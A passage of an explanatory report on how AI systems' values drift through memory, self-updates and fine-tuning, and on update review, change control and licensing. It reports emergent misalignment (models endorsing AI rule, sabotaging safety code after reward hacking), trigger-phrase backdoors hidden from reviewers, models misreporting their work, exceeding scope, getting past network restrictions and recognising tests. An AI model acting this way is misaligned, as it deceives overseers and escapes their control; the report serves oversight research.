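The study also suggests limiting what an agent reads as well as what it writes. A monitor examined the agent's retrieved entries before the agent answered, and caught at least 97% of the violations in two tests. The operator could then drop the suspicious entries or have the agent answer without memory. The 97% figure doesn't measure false alarms, which would determine how often the agent loses useful information.

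### SEABench

Das and colleagues built SEABench, a benchmark that compares agents that update themselves with identical agents that don't. The weights stay fixed, and in each run the agent may change only one of three things: its controller files (the standing instructions that set its policies), the way it manages memory, or its tools and skills. It first works through ordinary tasks for a fictional user and learns from feedback. The researchers then switch off updates and test it on tasks where its new habits might cause harm.

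The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unchanged versions failed none. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the changed one would fail. Counting every candidate task from the search, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (about 32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (about 24%). Even this gap is probably too wide, since the search kept revising tasks to make the changed agent fail.

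| What the agent could change | Safety failures in the selected tests | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 55.8% | A tool hides private data only if the agent asks it to |
| Controller files | 38.8% | A new "always" rule takes priority over an older safety rule |
| Memory | 37.1% | A note loses the details of when it applies |

An operator who limits memory but lets the agent write its own tools leaves open the route with the most failures. Tools are also harder to monitor. A program that read Kimi's reasoning before Kimi acted stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from controller or memory changes, but only 55% of those that came from tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

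### Drift within a single session

Limits on stored memory do not affect what happens during a session. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how models' behaviour changes as a record of past actions and rewards grows in the prompt. To instil good behaviour, they first trained some models with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They then kept the weights fixed during the experiment.

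In the first testbed, an agent could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool or by reasoning alone, which used fewer resources. It received up to five easy problems that did not need the tool, then hard ones that often did.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems: at start | After five easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems: at start | After five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
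| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Training had made Qwen more likely to use the tool, but a handful of easy successes undid this. Tool use in the Qwen models mostly declined over several rounds, rather than suddenly flipping as the word "tipping" suggests.

The second testbed was a game in which eight agents each decided whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Agents that stayed out kept what they had, so colluding was profitable on average only if it was more likely to succeed than fail. At this threshold, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time, against 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough, because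 early successes encouraged other agents to join. When six or eight were needed, early failures reduced collusion, often to almost zero. The history of earlier rounds could therefore strengthen good behaviour or weaken it, depending on what had worked.

Training was more effective in a third testbed, where two groups of agents bargained over a number that one group wanted to raise and the other to lower. Over six rounds, the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly proposed moves against their own side, but the DPO-trained agents rarely did. This is evidence against the paper's broader claim that current training gives only limited protection, or at least shows that how much it protects depends on the task.

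Limiting memory to a single session would not have prevented any of this drift if all the rounds took place in one session. Clearing the memory before each task would have prevented it, because an agent with fixed weights and no history is in its original state.

### Which values held in coding agents

Accumulated context weakens some values more than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, then made 12 requests in a row. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three pairs of values, with ten runs of each version, and neither weights nor stored memory changed.

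GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 adhered most reliably to privacy and security. When instructed to protect them, both models almost always did, even when comments urged otherwise. They were less reliable at following instructions to compromise privacy or security. When the instruction was to pass on raw user records and the comments favored privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never violating the instruction to violating it almost every time, and Haiku also drifted toward violating it. Both increasingly disobeyed an instruction to write passwords into the code when comments warned about security. When told to skip a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini was disobeying in every run by the ninth request, while Haiku rarely disobeyed.

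By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy in response to comments that anonymising the data made the product less accurate, and it told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

The result matters for safeguards, even though many people would approve of an agent that refuses to put passwords in its code. It suggests that an instruction is weaker when it opposes what the model learned in training, and that this weakness can grow over a long session. Someone who can edit the code could exploit this, for example by inventing a security concern in a comment to stop an agent from following a legitimate order. Starting a new session would clear the conversation but leave the comment in the file. The evidence is limited to three pairs of values and small, somewhat contrived projects.

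### A design for governing memory

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), a design that combines expiry, reviewed writes and resets. SSGM puts a layer of software between the agent and its memory, so the agent can't read or write entries directly.

1. When the agent needs information, the software finds the stored entries most similar to its query.
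2. A read filter removes entries that the current user has no permission to see, that lack proof of a trusted source, or that have gone stale.
3. The agent works with the remaining entries and proposes something new to remember.
4. A write gate compares the proposal with a protected set of core facts and rejects it if they contradict each other.
5. A separate log keeps the original record of every interaction, and nothing in it can be altered.
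6. At regular intervals, the software compares the working memory with the log and corrects it. It can also roll the memory back after a serious failure.

A memory entry's freshness is exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the agent last used it, η sets how quickly freshness fades and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days, κ at 1 and a cut-off of 0.5, an entry expires after about 21 days without use. Each use resets t to zero, so an entry that holds a bad habit never expires if the agent uses it every day.

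The periodic correction targets errors that build up as an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries. For example, a user who likes mildly spicy food might end up in memory as someone who loves very spicy food. If each summary adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T summaries could reach T × ε. Correcting the memory every N summaries limits the total to about N × ε, plus whatever error each correction leaves behind. With 10,000 summaries and a correction every 100, the limit is roughly a hundred times lower. The proof assumes that the corrections work, which needs testing.

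Lam and colleagues have not tested SSGM; they offer only hypotheses and ways to evaluate them. Liang and colleagues' findings also suggest a gap in the design. A note such as "do not ask for confirmation" contradicts no core fact, comes from a trusted source and stays fresh through constant use, so it would pass every check. Comparing it with the log might restore the original context, but raw transcripts also led to unsafe actions. SSGM looks better suited to keeping facts accurate than to stopping an agent from applying them too widely.

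### What it costs to hold a system fixed

The most immediate drawback of these restrictions is that they make agents less useful. In SEABench, agents that could update themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the same agents left unchanged. Kimi K2.5 got worse when it rewrote its tools, but an operator who forbids all learning should still expect to lose some performance. Under SSGM, checking every entry slows the agent down, and a strict write gate may reject a true change, such as a user's new address, because it contradicts the old one.

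A freeze also preserves faults. Freezing GPT-4o just before its update of April 25, 2025 would have spared users the more flattering version, but freezing it a day later would have kept that version in place. An operator who can't change the weights can still add an instruction, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work with misleading memories, reports that a safety instruction cut the attack success rate on question-answering from 76.2% to 55.5% in the first round but failed completely on multi-step workflows. A freeze therefore needs an exception for urgent repairs, and each repair is an update that someone must review.

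Holding an assistant's values fixed may also hold back the people who use it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with equations and a simulation of 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that best suit current social conditions. For a single user, the two rates of change are:

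change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, w is how quickly the user learns from the world, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. If E moves at a steady speed, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind it. At the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, twice that of a user uninfluenced by an assistant. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag grows to 220 steps.

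With λ at zero, the assistant's picture never changes and the lag grows without limit. If social conditions shift once and then stay fixed, the equations imply that this user moves only a third of the way to the new values and then stops. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in. In their simulations, users with assistants that strongly influenced them also took longer to recover from a sudden change, especially when the assistants updated slowly.

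In this model, the assistant's picture of its user goes out of date, so the result applies more directly to old memories than to frozen weights. Deleting the memory would remove that picture. But training also gives an assistant general assumptions about what people value, and those would go out of date too if its weights were frozen for a long time.

The model probably overstates the danger in one respect. Its simulated users rely less on an assistant whose picture of them is wrong, but the assistant's pull on their values does not weaken as they use it less. The model also treats adapting to E as beneficial, whatever E is. If society were moving towards cruelty, an assistant that slowed its users' adaptation would do some good. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but it includes no real users, so it doesn't show how strongly real assistants hold people to their old values.

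### When every system is frozen

If every system in a population is frozen, with fixed weights, instructions, tools and memory, only selection can shift the population's average. As long as no new systems arrive, that average must stay between the lowest and highest rates among the existing systems. For assistants A and B in the earlier example, average flattery must stay between 10% and 30%.

Within that range, the average can still move a long way, and it may get worse if people choose more useful systems that also fail more often. SEABench found failure rates of about 24% for unchanged agents and 32% for agents that had updated themselves. If two companies sold frozen copies of each kind, and the updated agents' share of use grew from 20% to 60% because they completed more tasks, the average failure rate would rise from 25.8% to 29.0%. The rates come from a search for failures, so the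 size of the rise is only illustrative. But an inspector who tested each system would find no change in its behavior since the freeze.

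## Reviewing updates before release

Even a frozen AI system sometimes needs a repair, and someone must review the changed version before it replaces the old one. The reviewer estimates Δz, the change in the system's behaviour. A careful review has five steps.

1. Define the permitted change. Before training starts, the developer writes down which tendency the update should alter and by how much, and sets a limit on how far every other tested tendency may move. A developer who waits for the results can choose limits that the update happens to meet.
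2. Compare the old and new versions on the same tests, with the same instructions, tools and judge, so that only the update differs.
3. Test tendencies that the update should leave alone.
4. Release in stages. A small random group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one.
5. Keep a way back, with the old weights, instructions and tools ready to restore.

The comparison needs a rule for uncertain results. Many reviewers approve an update if the tests show no significant change for the worse, which makes a harmful update more likely to pass when the test is weak. For the less consistent models in Kaplan's 30-question test, the smallest drift the test could reliably detect was at least 6.5 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.3. If an update caused such a model to flatter users 4 points more often, it would still pass about six times in ten. Under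 a stricter rule, reviewers would approve an update only if the results ruled out a rise of more than, say, 1 point. The developer would then need a bigger test, because even an update that changes nothing would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

Staged release can reveal failures that are too rare for any test set to catch. If a harmful reply occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a first stage of 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one, though someone still has to recognise it. Because users are assigned to the old or new version at random, a difference between the two groups is also good evidence that the update caused it.

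Restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour if the system has a memory. Notes the new version wrote about its users will remain after the rollback, so the operator needs a copy of the memory from before the release or a way to delete later entries.

### Why unrelated tendencies need testing

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on seemingly unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. When they asked it eight selected open-ended questions on other subjects, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

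A model trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment, as did a model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment. The misaligned models apparently generalised the habit of harming a user who hadn't asked for insecure code.

In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the prompt included the phrase, but less than 0.1% of the time when it didn't. A reviewer who didn't know the phrase would have found almost no misalignment.

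Later work reproduced the effect with other data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a very small model with half a billion weights.

These experiments used deliberately harmful data, so their rates don't show how often an ordinary update would cause the problem. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more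 likely. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of test runs. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a review that used only chat questions would have approved it.

No reviewer can test everything, so it would help to know where side effects will appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. If this holds for commercial updates, a developer could use it to choose which questions to test most heavily. The researchers also tried different learning schedules, but found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall,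 so developers probably can't rely on adjusting the schedule to avoid side effects.

### Trait hitchhiking

An unwanted tendency can also spread when the reward is exactly what the developer intended. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses "trait hitchhiking" to mean that training strengthens or weakens a trait the reward doesn't explicitly target. The paper compares this to a Soviet experiment in which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness and, within a few generations, also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

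Their explanation uses the Price equation at a smaller scale. The population is now all the answers one model might give, each weighted by its probability. The trait score s says how much of a trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so s doesn't change and the second term of the equation is zero. What remains is:

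change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

If training makes answers with the trait more likely on average, the trait rises, whatever the reason for the association. This selection happens among one system's answers, so in the equation for the whole population of systems it is within-system change and contributes to Δz.

Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, and the researchers controlled how strongly an irrelevant trait correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. A trait that no answer showed at the start could not rise.

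They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint supposedly from another person, but the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers. They varied how often the hints were right and ran each version three times, with 100 updates per run. To measure sycophancy, they tested whether replacing one wrong hint with another on the same question shifted the model's answer toward the new hint.

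| Hints during training | Effect of a wrong hint after training |
|---|---|
| None, or correct 10% or 25% of the time | Near zero |
| Correct 50%, 75% or 90% of the time | The model follows almost every wrong hint |

The covariance formula accounted for the final change to within 0.033 on average, where 1 is complete dependence on the hint. The 50% result is striking because half of those hints were wrong, though following them was still a good strategy for a model that struggled with the arithmetic, since the example question has four options and a guess would be right only 25% of the time. The experiment is a weaker demonstration than the simulation because following hints earned the model extra reward directly, whereas Belyaev's foxes got no advantage from floppy ears.

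A third experiment tracked 15 features of a larger model's internal activity while the model was trained on word problems. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers weakened. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although accuracy kept improving afterward. Nobody had established what the features meant, so this result supports the mathematics more than any claim about values.

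Before training starts, a reviewer should look at what high-scoring answers have in common. If the answers that users rate highly also flatter more, the update will probably increase flattery. The reviewer can't use the formula to predict by how much, because Soubki and colleagues use it to account for changes between two saved versions, not to forecast them. They suggest subtracting a penalty for each unwanted trait from the reward. This could work, but it trains the model against whatever measures the trait, and if that measure is faulty, Lo and Zhao's theorem on a wrong evaluation target applies. The reviewer should therefore use a separate test from the one that supplied the penalty.

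### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of an update review is OpenAI's release of a more flattering GPT-4o, described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Trait hitchhiking requires this kind of association, but OpenAI did not publish a measurement of it.

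The combined update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Passed, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |

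OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor tie-breaker because it measured how much people liked the new version, which is closely related to how many users it would attract. A reviewer who decides based on such a result will approve the same tendencies that market selection favours. Staged release gives little protection if the developer mainly measures popularity during it.

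The rollback worked better. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had that version ready to serve. Users lose this safeguard once a provider retires a model, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o.

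Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, a trial phase for volunteers.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its most capable model, over its behaviour. The release had been planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in OpenAI's own testing than its predecessor, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either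 point.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Jain described a difficult balance between making an agent push through obstacles and keeping it within its permissions. An agent that learns to persist may well also learn to work around restrictions, though OpenAI had yet to investigate what caused the regression. Eight days before news of the decision broke, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points out that this was a different model.

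Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI was now testing for the tendencies that got worse. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about its code or misbehaves in realistic work. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model such as Astra even from internal use. But the press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra give no failure rates or numerical limit, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard next time.

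The next version makes this harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the delay as time to establish stronger safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's summary of the tests, in which the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI evidently judged the decline acceptable this time, and it may have been much smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's.

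According to the summary, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that equal scores now mean GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse. The suspicion is reasonable, but the scores alone can't confirm it, because recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does.

A single test of a tendency can mislead even when the comparison is fair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new evaluation of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, exceeded its scope 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both tests concern staying within bounds, yet they rank the models in opposite order. A reviewer should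 therefore use several tests for any tendency that matters, preferably including one that the developer didn't design.

### Change control plans for medical AI

US medical device law turns the first step of a review into a formal document. The manufacturer of an approved device normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further submission.

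The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, including the criteria that each change must meet.
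3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the changes affect one another and what they do collectively.

For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still catches at least 95% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than before. If a retrained version catches 94%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because the changes should keep the device within its intended use.

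The method suits a product with one purpose and a clear standard of success. A general assistant has neither, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that keeping the list of intended changes short doesn't limit the unintended ones. A developer could still follow the method's sequence by having someone outside the team that wants to release the update agree to its limits before training begins. Whether a public authority should fill this role is a question about licensing.

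### When the EU treats a modified model as new

The EU's AI Act has separate tests for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment. The exemption works much like an FDA change control plan, although for many high-risk systems the provider carries out the assessment itself.

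Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the AI Act.

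Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the original trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples. At perhaps 500 tokens each, those examples total 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold.

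The threshold also doesn't apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. An update like the one in April 2025 would not legally create a new model, so the provider would have to keep its documentation current but would not have to start again. The legal tests are best treated as a minimum. Any change to weights, standing instructions or tools should trigger an internal review, however little computing power it takes.

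### How small approved changes add up

Comparing each update only with the version it replaces can let a system drift far from the original, even if every review works correctly. Suppose an assistant flatters in 10% of its answers, and a rule forbids any update that raises this by more than 1 point over the previous version. If the developer releases twelve updates that each add 0.5 points, all twelve pass, and the assistant ends up flattering in 16% of its answers. A second rule limiting the total rise over the original to 2 points would have stopped the fifth update.

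| Version | Flattery | Rise over the previous version (limit 1 point) | Rise over the original (limit 2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 10.5% | 0.5, passes | 0.5, passes |
| Update 4 | 12.0% | 0.5, passes | 2.0, passes |
| Update 5 | 12.5% | 0.5, passes | 2.5, fails |
| Update 12, if only the first rule applies | 16.0% | 0.5, passes | 6.0, fails |

The changes add up like this only if they all go in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower flattery by 0.5 points, the typical net change after twelve updates would be about 1.7 points. A steady drift needs a cause that persists across updates, such as a reward based on user ratings.

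Comparing with the original also makes the drift much easier to detect. At the noise level of Kaplan's less consistent models, a test would need about 5,000 questions to reliably detect a change of 0.5 points, but only about 35 to detect a change of 6. A developer who can run only small tests may therefore miss every individual step but could easily detect the total change.

The same law that created change control plans includes a fixed comparison of this kind. Many US devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that device has changed under a plan, section 515C requires the comparison to use the version the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. This prevents changes to one device from becoming the starting point for the next, although it doesn't limit how far the first device may change.

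A fixed original has drawbacks. The developer has to keep it in working order and retest it whenever the tests change. Some drift will also be deliberate, and a model that has rightly become more willing to discuss medication will eventually exceed a limit set years earlier. The developer then needs to choose a new original, and should do so openly and record the total change so far. If the latest release automatically becomes the new baseline, the second rule becomes the same as the first.

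### Shifts with no update to review

A review starts when someone proposes a change, so it misses drift that comes from memory, long sessions or unannounced changes to the serving software. It also misses cases where a business customer rewrites a model's instructions without telling the provider.

People may also start using a system in new ways. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Suppose an assistant flatters in 5% of ordinary answers and 20% of answers to personal questions. If personal questions grow from 10% to 30% of its use, its overall rate of flattery rises from 6.5% to 9.5%. A provider can catch this by regularly repeating the release tests with questions drawn from recent use.

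Repeating the tests still won't reveal selection, which changes no individual system.

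## Licensing deployment

The most direct way to limit selection is to keep some AI systems out of use. A deployment licence is a permission that a company must obtain before offering a system to users.

Licensing limits which systems can spread. In the earlier example, assistant A flattered in 10% of its answers and B in 30%. If a regulator had refused a licence to any assistant that flattered in more than 20%, B would never have reached the market. Average flattery would have been 10%, instead of rising from 20% to 24% as users moved to B. As long as no licensed system changes, the average can't exceed the limit. Selection still continues below the limit, since users could move from an assistant that flatters in 5% of its answers to one that flatters in 19%.

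### What a licence has to specify

The regulator must first decide what to license.

| Subject of the licence | Familiar example | What the licence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A bank's charter | Differences among the models that one company releases |
| Model | A car's type approval | Instructions, tools and memory that a customer adds |
| Use | A medicine's approval for one illness | Uses that nobody reports |

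The choice between licensing a model and licensing each use matters when one model serves as both a bank's help desk and a more flattering companion app. One model licence would cover both products, whereas licensing by use would require a separate licence for each and give the regulator many more applications to handle.

A licensing test may measure a capability, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or a tendency, such as how often it deceives people. Two equally capable models can differ widely in how often they deceive, so a capability test does little to filter models by their values.

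Rules on retaking the test also matter. Suppose the limit is 20%, an assistant's true rate of flattery is 22%, and the regulator asks 100 questions. The assistant has roughly a 36% chance of passing by luck. If the developer may try three times with fresh questions, the chance of passing at least once is about 74%.

A licence also needs a term and a rule on when the holder must apply again. Three US proposals differ on both. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in November 2026, would in effect license the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the procedure. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by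 another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far a framework and not a bill, would license the company as well. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter and would have to renew it every ten years. That is a long time in this industry, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. High-risk systems would also have to demonstrate their safety in a government testing facility before release. The charter could govern how a company behaves, but filtering values would depend on the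 separate approval of each system.

Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a developer could deploy a covered model only while complying with a federal testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. These requirements concern participation in testing, so a developer could meet them even if its model performed badly.

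### The nearest laws in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, neither the EU nor the US had a law requiring developers of general-purpose models to obtain a licence before release. China's filing system comes closest to such a requirement.

| Jurisdiction | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| China | Public services that can influence opinion need a security assessment and a filing | Authorities can order corrections or suspend the service |
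| EU | Providers of the largest models notify the European Commission and assess the risks themselves | The Commission can test a model and have it restricted or withdrawn |
| California, New York and Illinois | Large developers publish safety frameworks | They report serious incidents, and Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028 |

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, sets pass marks for the security assessment. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These thresholds limit how a service tends to behave, so the system filters values. Licensing spreads whatever tendencies the test rewards, and here those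 include the state's own values, because the measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. A provider whose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks and manage the model's risks, but it doesn't need approval to release the model. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, and assessing it is more relevant to a model's values than testing its knowledge of weapons. These rules may deter a careless release, but a system that the provider wrongly considers safe can gain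 users until the Commission acts.

The US states rely mainly on disclosure. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam's *United States* reports that California's law took effect in January 2026, that New York's RAISE Act, which also makes developers register, follows in January 2027, and that Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. These audits can show that a company kept its promises, but they won't cover flattery if the company never promised to limit it.

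President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary testing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes section 3(c), under which nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a de facto licensing regime. That seems a fair description of the government's power to stop a model, but such a regime is a weak filter on values because developers have no published standard of behaviour to meet.

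### Arguments over a US licence

Many of the proposals in Congress would let the government block models rather than require a licence for them. The government would then have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas licensing puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must show that its system meets the conditions.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would make it hard for the government to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to do so, and only by asking a federal judge. It would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would not cover a model that flattered or misled millions of people. The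 Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt deployment.

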